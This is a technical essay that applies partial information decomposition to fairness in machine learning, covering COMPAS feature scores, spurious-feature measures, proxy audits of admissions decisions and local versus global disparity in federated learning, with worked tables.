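COMPAS is a commercial program that some American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica investigated it in 2016 and published the criminal histories of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. Khodadadian and colleagues kept 5,334 complete records, of 3,247 African American and 2,087 Caucasian defendants. They used five features from these records and did not study the program's own risk ratings. They grouped the values of three features: age (under 25, 25 to 45, over 45), prior counts (none, one to three, more than three) and length of stay (up to a week, up to three months, longer). The other two, gender and charge degree (misdemeanor or felony), have two values each.

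| Feature | Accuracy score (hundredths) | Discrimination score (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.79 | 6.09 |
| Prior counts | 3.61 | 5.05 |
| Length of stay | 1.83 | 2.31 |
| Gender | 0.42 | 1.68 |
| Charge degree | 0.17 | 1.39 |

The discrimination scores look negligible mostly because each is the product of three small numbers. They add up to 16.5 millionths, the score of all five features together, and three factors of about 0.025 bits each would produce a score of about that size. The scores are in cubic bits, which have no practical meaning, so they are useful only for comparing features.

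The accuracy scores are easier to interpret. They add up to I(Y;X|Z), the information that all five features give about a new arrest once race is known, which is about 0.08. If the unit is bits, that is less than a tenth of the uncertainty in an outcome that happens about half the time. These features are weak predictors, so the choice of which to keep affects only a small amount of information.

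Prior counts are twice as useful as any other feature but nearly as discriminatory as age. The label records arrests, not crimes. If police in some neighborhoods arrest people more readily for the same conduct, both the prior counts and the label will reflect this, which will partly explain why the feature looks accurate. A real difference in reoffending between the groups could produce the same joint distribution of Z, X and Y. The scores use only that distribution, so they cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

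The assumption that race affects the label only through the features is also doubtful here, because five coarse features are unlikely to capture every way race affects new arrests. What they miss would be Uni(Y:Z|X), the information about arrests that is in race but not in the features. A model without race as an input could not learn this information from these features alone, and none of the scores includes it.

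### Retraining with one feature removed

To test whether the scores predict each feature's effect on a trained model, Khodadadian and colleagues trained a classifier on all five features, then retrained it five times, leaving out a different feature each time. They measured error by cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and bias by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions for the two racial groups.

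Leaving out age or prior counts, the two features with the highest discrimination scores, gave the lowest bias. Leaving out charge degree or gender barely changed the error, as expected from their low accuracy scores. Khodadadian and colleagues add that Hao Wang, Berk Ustun and Flavio Calmon had also identified age and prior counts as proxies in an earlier analysis.

The agreement is encouraging, but the test is easy. There are only ten ways to pick two features out of five, so a random ranking would put the right pair on top one time in ten. More importantly, the comparison has no baseline. Nobody checked whether I(X;Z), which is much simpler to compute for each feature, gives the same pair. Bias in the retrained models is also measured by statistical parity, which does not test the two factors that involve Y.

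The sample is also small for the number of groups. The features have 108 possible combinations of values, or 432 counting race and the label, so there are only about 12 people on average in each of the 432. The paper gives no margins of error for the scores, and the small difference between the scores for gender and charge degree may well be noise.

For a second test, Khodadadian and colleagues used synthetic data. They drew a causal graph with five features, gave each variable a random dependence on its causes, and computed the scores from the resulting distribution. They then trained neural networks on the data 100 times with random splits.

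| Feature | Accuracy score (hundredths) | Discrimination score (ten-millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.027 | 2.79 |
| X₂ | 0.052 | 0.09 |
| X₃ | 4.467 | 0.10 |
| X₄ | 3.122 | 0.09 |
| X₅ | 0.141 | 1.43 |

Removing X₃ or X₄ increased the error most, and removing X₁ gave the lowest bias, as the scores predicted. The choice is easy in this dataset because the features that predict the label are not the ones that contribute to discrimination, so a developer could drop X₁ with almost no loss of accuracy. In the COMPAS records, by contrast, age and prior counts are both useful for prediction and discriminatory.

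### Combining the two scores

To choose features, Khodadadian and colleagues combine the scores:

combined score = accuracy score − α × discrimination score

where α is a positive weight that the developer picks. They report no combined scores for COMPAS, but the table above is enough to work them out. A feature's combined score reaches zero when α equals its accuracy score divided by its discrimination score:

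| Feature | α at which the combined score reaches zero |
|---|---|
| Charge degree | 1,238 |
| Gender | 2,484 |
| Age | 2,938 |
| Prior counts | 7,157 |
| Length of stay | 7,909 |

Suppose the developer drops every feature with a negative score. As α rises, the developer drops charge degree first, although it is the least discriminatory of the five features. When α is between about 1,240 and 2,480, charge degree is the only feature dropped, and it accounts for just 8% of the total discrimination score. Age, the most discriminatory feature, is dropped third. A developer who cares enough about fairness to drop prior counts would also drop every other feature except length of stay.

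This follows from the formula, since the order depends only on the ratio of the two scores. Charge degree predicts so little that even a small discrimination score outweighs its predictive value. This order is defensible on efficiency grounds, but it would surprise a developer who expects a fairness penalty to remove the worst proxy first. The penalty does work that way in the synthetic data, where the score for X₁ turns negative near α = 970 and the score for the next feature, X₅, only near 9,900.

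A developer could instead drop the feature with the lowest combined score. Charge degree still scores lowest until α reaches about 3,440, after which age does. Prior counts never score lowest, because age is both less accurate and more discriminatory.

α has no natural value because it converts cubic bits into bits. Switching from bits to nats multiplies the accuracy scores by 0.69 and the discrimination scores by 0.33. This roughly doubles every threshold in the table but doesn't change their order. The scores also depend on which other features are present, so a careful developer would recompute them after removing each feature.

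### When the label is the sensitive attribute

The discrimination score is a product, so it is zero whenever one of its factors is zero. Suppose the police in a town arrest everyone in one racial group and nobody in the other, and home district coincides exactly with race. If the groups are equally large, arrest (Y), home district (X) and race (Z) are the same fair coin flip. The redundancy and I(X;Z) are then both 1 bit, their maximum. But the arrest label already determines race, so I(X;Z|Y) is 0 and the discrimination score is 0.

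The labels are about as biased as they can be, yet the feature a model would use to reproduce that bias gets the best possible score. Plain mutual information is 1 bit, which would have signaled the problem.

The score goes wrong before that extreme. Keep X identical to Z and let the label match race for only some people, equally often in both groups. The redundancy is then I(Y;Z), I(X;Z) is 1 bit, and I(X;Z|Y) is 1 − I(Y;Z):

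| Label matches race for | Redundancy | I(X;Z given Y) | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 89% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 95% | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0.204 |
| 99% | 0.919 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As the label matches race for fewer people, the score rises until the match reaches 89%, then falls. The causal assumptions exclude a feature that duplicates race exactly, but they allow one that matches race for 99.9% of people, and its scores would be almost the same.

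The accuracy score does not fix the problem in the town example. Race determines the label there, so the home district's accuracy score is also zero, and its combined score is zero for every α. A developer who drops only features with negative scores would keep the home district.

A different formula would help only if it gave up one of the required properties. Khodadadian and colleagues require a score of zero whenever the features are independent of race given the label, as they are in this town. Like equalized odds, this requirement does not account for unfair labels.

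Label bias matters a lot in practice. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments that changed a fraction of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative before training. The resulting models recognized fewer of that group's true positives. Changing the labels affected fairness considerably more than having too few of the group in the data, and changing even a fifth of them had a sizable effect.

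But the discrimination score would still register bias of that kind. If half of each group deserves a positive label but everyone in one group is labeled negative, I(Y;Z) is 0.311 bits and a feature identical to Z scores 0.214. The scores in the table start to fall only when the label gives more than half a bit of information about race, and COMPAS is far below that. Because scores can fall this way, a low score is not good evidence of fair labels, but the effect probably did not distort the COMPAS ranking.

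### Predicting which datasets will mislead a model

Later work with the label as target examines the related question of whether a dataset will lead a model to rely on the wrong feature. *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2024) divides the inputs into core features F, which ought to determine the label, and spurious features B, which are only associated with it in the data. Its standard example is Waterbird, a set of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A classifier can do well on these photographs by using the background, and then misclassify a duck in a field.

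One measure of a dataset's spuriousness is Uni(Y:B|F), the information about the label Y that the background B has and the bird F lacks. When it is zero, someone who sees only the bird could imitate everything the background reveals about the label. When it is large, a model is expected to use the background.

Halder and colleagues use the same decomposition as the discrimination score but treat a different part of it as the problem. With race as Z in place of the background, and the other features as X, the redundant part is Red(Y:X,Z) = I(Y;Z) − Uni(Y:Z|X). Khodadadian and colleagues worry about this part because their model is not given race and can only get the information from the other features. Halder and colleagues worry about the unique part, Uni(Y:Z|X), because an image classifier sees the background along with the bird and can use information that only the background provides.

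Photographs have far too many possible values to count, so they first reduce them:

1. Separate the foreground from the background in each image.
2. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, to sort the foregrounds and the backgrounds into a small number of clusters.
3. Count how often each combination of foreground cluster, background cluster and label occurs, and compute the components with dit.

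For the comparison, they fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and recorded its accuracy on the rarest kind of image, such as waterbirds on land. Their other two datasets, Dominoes 1.0 and 2.0, put a handwritten 0 or 1 above a picture of a car or truck. The classifier has to recognize the vehicle, and the digit usually indicates which one it is. They also tried remedies, including sampling all groups equally and replacing each background with two half-backgrounds side by side.

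| Dataset | Unique to background, original | Worst-group accuracy | Unique, equal sampling | Worst-group accuracy | Unique, half-backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 0.167 | 29.8% | 0.0001 | 86.6% | 0.0001 | 93.0% |
| Dominoes 1.0 | 0.173 | 90.7% | 0.0002 | 91.4% | under 0.0001 | 96.5% |
| Dominoes 2.0 | 0.562 | 79.8% | 0.246 | 86.9% | under 0.0001 | 87.4% |

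Within each dataset, the original version has the most unique information in the background and the lowest worst-group accuracy. However, less unique information does not always go with higher accuracy. In Dominoes 2.0, laying one whole background over another cut the unique information to almost nothing, but accuracy was 85.5%, below the 86.9% for equal sampling.

The measure, computed from the data alone, poorly predicts which datasets will mislead a classifier. Waterbird and Dominoes 1.0 have nearly the same spuriousness, 0.167 and 0.173 bits, but worst-group accuracy is 30% on one and 91% on the other.

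The likely reason is that the clusters capture some features much better than others. In Dominoes 1.0, the group sizes imply that the digit in the background carries 0.189 bits about the vehicle, and the estimates for it add up to 0.188. But the estimates assign only 0.015 bits to the picture of the vehicle, even though people can easily tell from it whether the vehicle is a car or a truck. For Waterbird, the estimate for the bird is 0.006 bits, although the classifier got 87% of the worst group right once the sampling was equal. In Dominoes 2.0, the estimate for the background is 0.591 bits, more than double the 0.247 bits that the published group sizes allow.

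If the foreground identifies the bird or vehicle with certainty, the measure would be zero on all three datasets when computed with exact information, because nothing in the background can then be unique, however strongly it correlates with the label. The values are positive because the clusters discard most of what the foreground contains. They may still be useful as a measure of how easy a pattern is to extract, since a network also learns some patterns more easily than others. Halder and colleagues warn that small changes to a dataset can greatly change the values, and that the user has to decide which features are core.

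In a revised version of *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2025) compare several candidate measures on examples and counterexamples, then propose a new one. They report that it agrees with worst-group accuracy across six benchmark datasets.

None of the three datasets in the 2024 experiments involves a protected group, so the results are not direct evidence about race or gender. The link to fairness is easiest to see in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers often use to study the same problem. The task is to recognize blond hair, and the vast majority of the blond people pictured are women. Gender then has the same role as the background, and blond men are the most likely to be misclassified.

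## Finding proxies in admissions decisions

A university's records usually show what each applicant submitted and who was admitted, but an auditor can't rerun the decision process. A committee may start from a computed score, add impressions from interviews and then debate the applicants. Two applicants with the same record can get different decisions, and the committee often knows each applicant's gender.

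*Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover, 2022) examines how much each recorded feature could have contributed to the disparity in such decisions, measured by I(Z;Ŷ). The debate over whether the GRE, a standardized test for graduate admissions, causes disparities between groups motivates the work. Pal reports that several graduate programs have dropped the test or made it optional.

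The hiring measures required a list of critical features at the start. Here the auditor first scores every feature, and people can then debate whether the high-scoring ones belong in the process.

### Two ways to credit a feature

An auditor who can run the model can change a feature and watch the output. One of the two main versions of SHAP, a popular method for explaining single predictions, works this way. Dutta and colleagues apply the idea to disparity, which they measure as the mutual information between gender and the output. They run the model with real values for some features and constants, such as averages, for the rest. A feature's interventional contribution is the average rise in disparity when its real values replace the constant. They compute this average with the Shapley value, as Khodadadian and colleagues did for feature scores computed without a model.

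The distributional approach needs only the joint distribution of gender, features and decisions, not access to the model. It starts from Red(Z:Ŷ,Xi), the part of the disparity that feature Xi could have contributed by itself. Dutta and colleagues extend this to sets of features, again using the Shapley value. They add the features in random order and define each feature's potential contribution as the average increase in redundant information when it is added. They call the contribution "potential" because the auditor cannot check whether changing the feature would change the disparity.

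### Three thought experiments

Dutta and colleagues compare the two approaches on three invented admissions processes. Gender (Z) and ability (U) are independent fair coin flips, and amounts of information are in bits.

| Process | X₁ | X₂ | Decision | I(Z;Ŷ) | Interventional contributions | Potential contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two matching courses | Z + U | Z + U | X₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
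| Amplification | Z + U | U | X₁ − X₂ = Z | 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Masking | Z | U | Z⊕U | 0 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 and 0 |

In the first process, each applicant's scores in the two courses are identical, and the university uses only one of them. The interventional approach correctly attributes none of the disparity to the unused course. But if the university dropped the course it uses and retrained its model on the other, all 0.5 bits of disparity could return. The two courses have equal potential contributions because either could have carried the disparity.

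The second process uses the same arithmetic as the company's hiring process, which subtracted an aptitude test score from a coding test score. The first course contributes 0.5 bits if it is added before the second and 1 bit if it is added after, for an average of 0.75 bits. The second course contributes nothing if it is added first, but 0.5 bits if it is added after the first, because subtracting ability from the first score isolates gender.

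The third process admits high scorers from one group and low scorers from the other, like the advertising campaign that excluded skilled women. Gender alone would produce 1 bit of disparity, but adding the course score hides it, so the course score has a negative interventional contribution. Dutta and Hamman later describe interventional contributions as non-negative, which this example contradicts. The potential contributions are all zero, because none can be negative and their sum cannot exceed I(Z;Ŷ), which is zero here. The distributional approach therefore misses all masked disparity whenever the decisions look balanced.

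SHAP users disagree about a similar choice. In an example from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), a model uses only X₁, and X₂ is a noisy copy of X₁. Interventional SHAP gives X₂ a value of zero. Conditional SHAP, which fills in missing features with values that are likely given the known ones, gives X₂ a nonzero value.

The two versions agree only when the features are independent, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). It cites Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, who prefer the interventional version for almost all uses because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because changing one feature at a time can test the model on people who could not exist. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) recommends the interventional version for applicants who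 want to know why a model made its prediction, and the conditional one for scientific discovery. An admissions auditor may need the interventional version to find what the current process uses and the conditional one to anticipate what a replacement could use.

### What each component says about a candidate proxy

The auditor can also decompose the information that the decision and a single feature provide about gender.

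| Component | Meaning of a positive value |
|---|---|
| Red(Z:Ŷ,Xi) | The feature could have carried this much of the disparity |
| Uni(Z:Ŷ given Xi) | Something besides the feature must have contributed |
| Uni(Z:Xi given Ŷ) | The feature has information about gender that the decision did not pass on |
| Syn(Z:Ŷ,Xi) | The decision and the feature reveal this much only together |

The second row supports the firmest conclusion, because a positive value rules out that the committee decided from the feature alone, perhaps with some randomness unrelated to gender. Such a decision would have no unique information about gender. Something else must therefore have contributed to the decision, but it need not be a proxy by itself. In the amplification example, it is a course score unrelated to gender.

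The third row is weaker evidence because a yes-or-no decision can't preserve every detail of a score. A committee may have relied heavily on a feature even if its decisions contain only part of the feature's information.

### The admissions case study

Dutta and colleagues try the method on 10,000 simulated applicants to a college, half of them men (Z = 1). There are three features:

- GPA: U₁, which is 1 for the 10% of applicants whose grades are above a threshold
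- GRE: Z + U₂, where U₂ is a fair coin flip representing ability
- Recommendation letters: U₂

The committee adds up the three features to get Z + U₁ + 2U₂. A manual evaluation then adds a point for a random 10% of applicants. The auditor sees the features and the final score, but not the formula.

Dutta and colleagues estimated the components from the sample with dit. The exact values below come from working through the probabilities by hand.

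| Feature | I(Z;Xi) | Redundant | Unique to decision | Unique to feature | Synergistic | Potential contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPA | 0 | 0 | 0.477 | 0 | 0.172 | 0 |
| GRE | 0.5 | 0.397 | 0.079 | 0.103 | 0.237 | 0.437 |
| Letters | 0 | 0 | 0.477 | 0 | 0.157 | 0.040 |

The disparity is 0.477 bits. The GRE alone could have carried 0.397 of them, so something else must have contributed. That something is the letters, which carry no information about gender on their own but reveal it exactly in combination with the GRE. The redundant information for the pair is the full 0.477 bits, and the Shapley value splits the extra 0.079 between them. (In one online copy of the paper, 90% of applicants are above the GPA threshold, which would lower the disparity to 0.45 bits and the GRE's contribution to 0.41.)

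To find the letters' role, the auditor has to measure redundancy for pairs of features. Measuring synergy would not have revealed it, because GPA has more synergy with the decision than the letters do, even though GPA has no relation to gender, alone or in combination with the other features. As with the coding score in Model 2, knowing the GPA only removes noise from the final score.

A feature's potential contribution also doesn't predict how removing the feature would change the disparity. If the committee dropped the letters and added up GPA, the GRE and the manual evaluation, the disparity would fall from 0.477 to 0.351 bits. That drop is about three times the letters' potential contribution.

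The same final scores could also have come from a committee that never looked at the GRE. The committee could give men an extra point directly, then add GPA, twice the letters score and the manual evaluation. The data would be identical, so the GRE would still have a potential contribution of 0.437 bits. Dutta and colleagues make a related point about hidden formulas, but their alternative, X₁ + 2X₂ − X₃, produces a different score, 2Z + U₁ + U₂.

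The number of feature sets doubles with each feature, so 15 features give 32,768 sets. Dutta and colleagues propose a way to check fewer of them. Redundancy never falls when a feature joins a set, and it never exceeds I(Z;Ŷ). Once a set's redundancy is within a small amount ε of that limit, more features can raise it by at most ε, so the auditor can skip larger sets that include those features.

### Duplicate features and zip code digits

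Two small examples, derived here from the definitions, show what single-feature redundancy and the Shapley value each leave out.

In the first case, two features are both identical to the sensitive attribute, X₁ = X₂ = Z, and the model outputs X₁. In the second, D₁ and D₂ are two digits of a zip code. They are independent fair coin flips, but together they determine race, Z = D₁⊕D₂, and the model outputs D₁⊕D₂. Both models output Z, so both have 1 bit of disparity.

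| Measure | X₁ (used) | X₂ (ignored) | D₁ | D₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(Z;Xi) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red(Z:Ŷ,Xi) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Potential contribution | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interventional contribution | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Largest disparity possible after removing the feature | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Single-feature redundancy assigns 1 bit to each of the two copies, so their total is twice the actual disparity, even though the model doesn't use X₂. It assigns 0 bits to each digit, although the two digits together are a perfect proxy.

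The Shapley value makes the contributions add up correctly, but all four features now have the same potential contribution. Removing one copy would not reduce the disparity, because a new model could use the other, whereas removing one digit would eliminate it. An auditor can tell these cases apart by reporting the redundancy of each feature alone and of the pair. Both pairs have 1 bit together, but each copy has 1 bit alone and each digit has 0.

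*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI* (2025) defines a proxy in a way that allows for such combinations. It calls a variable a proxy if, in some context, knowing its value lets someone infer the protected attribute, where a context is a condition on other variables. Under this definition D₁ is a proxy for race, since anyone who knows that D₂ is 0 can infer race from D₁.

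The digits also cause problems for a common way of explaining group gaps, which is to compare each feature's average SHAP value between the groups. Scott Lundberg proposed this method in 2020. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that predictions can depend on Z even when every feature's SHAP value is independent of it, and that predictions can be independent of Z even when some feature's SHAP value depends on it. Suppose a model outputs D₁ + D₂. The output is 1 for everyone in one racial group and 0 or 2 for everyone in the other, so it reveals race completely. But each digit's interventional SHAP value is the digit minus one half, which is independent of race.

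Feature-by-feature explanations can still find proxies that act separately. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) uses a related method on census income data and identifies marital status, age and weekly work hours as sources of gender disparity.

### Screening features by mutual information

A simpler audit would calculate I(Z;Xi) for each feature and flag the high values. This ignores the decisions, so it would flag a feature that reveals gender even if the university admits men and women at the same rate and doesn't use that feature. Redundancy is zero for every feature in that case.

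When there are two groups and the decisions show a disparity between them, any feature that carries some information about Z also has some redundancy with the decisions. This is because someone who knew only the feature, or only the decision, could add enough noise to produce the same weak indicator of Z. Redundancy is therefore positive for the same features as I(Z;Xi), including those the committee ignored, but the two measures differ in how much they attribute to each feature.

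Suppose a university has equal numbers of male and female applicants and admits 60% of the men and 40% of the women, a disparity of 0.029 bits. Three features each indicate gender with the accuracy shown, which is the same for men and women:

| Accuracy as an indicator of gender | I(Z;Xi) | Redundant with decision | Unique to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.714 | 0.029 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.119 | 0.029 | 0 |
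| 55% | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.022 |

Mutual information makes the first feature look six times as important as the second. Redundancy shows that either could have accounted for the whole disparity, and that the third is too weak to have done so alone. Redundancy can therefore rule out a feature as the sole source, but the audit cannot distinguish between the first two.

With more than two groups, a feature can also count as a proxy under mutual information but not under redundancy. Suppose Z records both gender and race, with four equally common groups. If home district reveals race and nothing about gender, I(Z;Xi) is 1 bit. If the university admits all the men and none of the women, the decision also gives 1 bit about Z, but that bit is about gender, so none of it is redundant with home district.

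### Disparity outside the recorded features

Dutta and colleagues also use the method to look for influences missing from the records. The potential contributions of all the features add up to Red(Z:Ŷ,X), where X is the full set of features. The difference between I(Z;Ŷ) and this sum is Uni(Z:Ŷ|X), which they call unexplained disparity. A model that used only the recorded features would have zero unexplained disparity, so a positive value means that the committee used something else associated with gender.

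A committee can use gender directly and still have an unexplained disparity of zero. The committee that gave men an extra point does, because the GRE and the letters together reveal gender and so could account for any effect of gender on its decisions. The company that hired by hobby went undetected for the same reason.

American college admissions are now a large practical case for finding proxies. In December 2025 the Department of Education added the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS) to its college data collection to find out whether colleges give preference by race. Selective four-year colleges must report applications and admissions by race and sex, broken down by grades, test scores, family income and other characteristics, according to South Carolina's Commission on Higher Education.

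The Institute for Higher Education Policy's *All the ways ED's latest admissions data collection went wrong* (2026) argues that the data cannot prove whether race was a determining factor in a decision, which is what the department wants to find out. The institute's *Three Major Concerns About ED's New Admissions Data Collection* points out that the data omit athletics and legacy preferences, the latter of which help relatives of alumni or donors.

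The decomposition supports that objection. If admissions decisions contained unique information about race relative to all the reported features, the college might have used race, but it might instead have used legacy preferences that favor one racial group. If the decisions contained no unique information, the college might still have used race, because test scores and income together could reveal enough about race to account for the disparity.

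The single-feature components would at least be easy to calculate. Under Bertschinger and colleagues' definition, Red(Z:Ŷ,Xi) requires only two tables, one of admission decisions by race and one of applicants' test scores by race, so an auditor could calculate it without records linking test scores to decisions. Potential contributions require more data, because they depend on how the features combine within each group.

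Some institutions lack even basic admissions records. *Institutions Outline Challenges Collecting ACTS Data* (Alonso, 2026) reports that only 17% of 596 institutions had all seven years of undergraduate admissions data that ACTS required. Some had not kept data on applicants who didn't enroll. Without data on rejected applicants, an auditor cannot calculate I(Z;Ŷ) for admissions.

### What requires access to the process

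Changing one input and nothing else would expose the hobby model. It would also distinguish the committee that added GRE scores from the one that ignored them and favored men directly. With a human committee, this test could mean submitting matched fictitious applications.

An auditor with access to the model can detect proxy use, in the causal sense described for job advertisements, only by also testing combinations of inputs. Changing one zip code digit would change the model's output, but that effect alone would not show that the two digits together encode race. The auditor would also have to check how the pair of digits relates to race.

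*Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) applies the same kind of decomposition to the effects of changing variables rather than the information they carry. This could distinguish features that affect decisions on their own from those that do so only in combination, but the number of components grows faster than exponentially with the number of features.

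## Fairness at each bank and across all banks

In federated learning, several organizations train one model together without sharing their data. A central server sends the current model to each organization, which trains it on its own records and returns the new weights. The server averages these weights into the next version, and this repeats until the shared model is good enough. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025) presents the method as a way to reduce privacy risks, since raw data stays where it is. *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman, 2023) gives the example of banks that want a joint credit model but cannot legally share customer data.

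Each bank can check how the model treats its own male and female customers, but no bank has the records of everyone the model will evaluate. Hamman and Dutta point out that a model can be fair at every bank and unfair across all of them, or the reverse. They use the decomposition to work out when the two kinds of fairness agree.

### Local and overall disparity

Let S be the bank a customer uses. Overall disparity, which Hamman and Dutta call global, is the familiar I(Z;Ŷ), calculated for all the banks' customers together. Local disparity is I(Z;Ŷ|S), the average of the disparities at the individual banks, weighted by their numbers of customers. It is zero exactly when every bank approves its male and female customers at the same rate. With the decision and the bank as the two sources of information about gender, the identities for the components become

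I(Z;Ŷ) = Uni(Z:Ŷ|S) + Red(Z:Ŷ,S)

I(Z;Ŷ|S) = Uni(Z:Ŷ|S) + Syn(Z:Ŷ,S)

Unique information therefore counts toward both disparities, redundant information only toward the overall one, and synergistic information only toward the local one.

The paper calls the synergistic part "masked disparity". Anyone with the joint distribution of gender, bank and decision can compute it. The masked disparity in the job advertisements was a different quantity. It was a hidden causal influence of gender, and measuring it required a causal model.

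Hamman and Dutta illustrate the components with three lending models. Suppose there are two banks of equal size, East and West, and equal numbers of men and women overall. Information is measured in bits.

| Who gets a loan | Men at East | Men at West | Overall | Local | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only men, at both banks | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
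| Everyone at East, no one at West | 90% | 10% | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Men at East, women at West | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When only men get loans, the decision reveals gender completely and the bank reveals nothing about it, so all the information about gender is unique to the decision.

When everyone at East gets a loan, each bank treats its own men and women identically, but across both banks 90% of men and 10% of women get loans. The bank is a proxy for gender. Knowing a customer's bank is enough to know the decision, so the decision has no unique information about gender. In the hiring cases, information that the decision shared with a critical feature was exempt. Here the decision shares that information with the bank instead, and it counts as unfair overall.

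When East lends only to men and West only to women, half of all men and half of all women get loans. The formula is the same as in the advertising campaign, Ŷ = Z⊕S, with the bank in place of coding skill. A shared model could behave this way only if its inputs helped distinguish the banks. Banks may also adapt the shared model to their own customers, which makes this pattern easier to produce. The same identities hold for adapted models.

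Which disparity matters more depends on the use. In *Global Group Fairness in Federated Learning via Function Tracking*, Rychener, Kuhn and Hu (2025) suggest that banks with a joint credit model may want to avoid gender discrimination across the entire population, while companies that jointly train a model to rank job applicants may want to avoid racial discrimination at each company. Fairness toward the participating organizations is a separate subject. The survey *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (2026) lists several versions of it, including larger rewards for those that contribute more to the training.

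### When one kind of fairness brings the other

None of the components can be negative, so if local disparity is zero, unique and synergistic information must both be zero. Overall disparity then equals the redundant information. A locally fair model is therefore also fair overall exactly when its redundant information is zero.

One way to guarantee this is to have the same ratio of men to women at every bank. Redundancy cannot exceed I(Z;S), the information that a customer's bank gives about their gender, which is zero when the ratios are equal. But the model's designer can't choose the banks' customers, so Hamman and Dutta also look for a condition on the model.

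Equal approval rates at every bank are not enough by themselves to remove the redundancy. Suppose West has only female customers and approves half of them, while East has equal numbers of men and women and approves only the men. Both banks approve half their customers, yet the model approves every man and a third of the women. Overall disparity is 0.311 bits, all of it redundant under the decomposition. Hamman and Dutta prove that equal approval rates remove the redundancy if synergy is also zero, but here synergy is 0.5 bits.

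For a locally fair model, the same reasoning puts a ceiling on overall disparity. It can't exceed I(Z;S) or I(Ŷ;S), whichever is smaller. A table in Wang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning*, can serve as a test. Two college departments each treat men and women alike:

| Department | Women applying | Men applying | Accepted, both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 20% |
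| B | 10 | 90 | 80% |

The college as a whole admits 26% of women and 74% of men. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within every group changes or disappears when the groups are combined. The overall disparity is 0.173 bits, all of it redundant. It can be at most 0.278 bits, which limits the acceptance gap to 62 percentage points, compared with the actual gap of 48 points.

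Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without information theory. They prove that the overall gap is at most the largest local gap plus a coefficient for how much the ratio of women to men varies between departments. For their own table, that coefficient is 8, or 800 percentage points, which is too large to be useful, since no gap can exceed 100 points. With 55% women in one department and 45% in the other, their bound would cap the overall gap at 22 points. The information ceiling in that case is 10 points, which is the largest gap a locally fair process could produce, by accepting everyone in one department and no one in the other.

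Conversely, if overall disparity is zero, unique and redundant information are both zero, so local disparity equals the synergy. Overall fairness therefore ensures local fairness exactly when synergy is zero. Synergy is zero if the bank gives no further information about gender once the decision is known.

Subtracting one identity from the other shows that local disparity is lower than overall disparity whenever synergy is smaller than redundancy. Hamman and Dutta also write that local disparity is always lower "if and only if" synergy is zero, but the "only if" is too strong. In several of their own experiments, local disparity is lower and synergy is well above zero.

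### How the division of customers changes the components

The theorems follow almost immediately from the two identities. They apply to a finished model, so they don't predict what happens to the components when someone changes the model to make it fairer.

East and West are again the same size, with equal numbers of men and women in total. Suppose they share a model that approves 80% of men and 20% of women at each bank. The approval gap is then 60 percentage points at each bank and overall, however men and women are distributed between the banks.

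| Men at East | Men at West | Overall | Local | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.278 | 0.236 | 0.159 | 0.119 | 0.077 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.278 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.278 | 0.105 |

As the customers separate by gender between banks, the unique information disappears, even though the model treats men and women exactly as before. At 90%, the figures are the same as for the company that hired by hobby, with the bank in place of the unused coding test.

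Local disparity in bits also falls while the local gap stays at 60 points, as happened at North Bank when women were only a tenth of the applicants. The synergy in the last row comes from combining two imperfect indicators of gender, the bank and the decision. It does not come from banks favoring opposite sexes, since both favor men.

Local measures can reduce the 0.278 bits of redundancy in the last row. The model there approves 74% of customers at East and 26% at West. If each bank kept its approval rate but applied it equally to men and women, 69% of men and 31% of women would get loans, and overall disparity would fall to 0.109 bits. If both banks also adopted the same rate, it would fall to zero. The model that approves everyone at East and no one at West also has only redundant information, but local measures cannot reduce its disparity because each bank is already fair to its own customers.

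### The best accuracy under both constraints

How accurate can a model be if it must limit both disparities? Hamman and Dutta turn this into an optimization that they call the Accuracy and Global-Local Fairness Optimality Problem. It takes the joint distribution of gender, bank and true label as given and searches over every possible way of assigning decisions:

minimize Pr(Ŷ ≠ Y), subject to I(Z;Ŷ) ≤ ε_g and I(Z;Ŷ|S) ≤ ε_l

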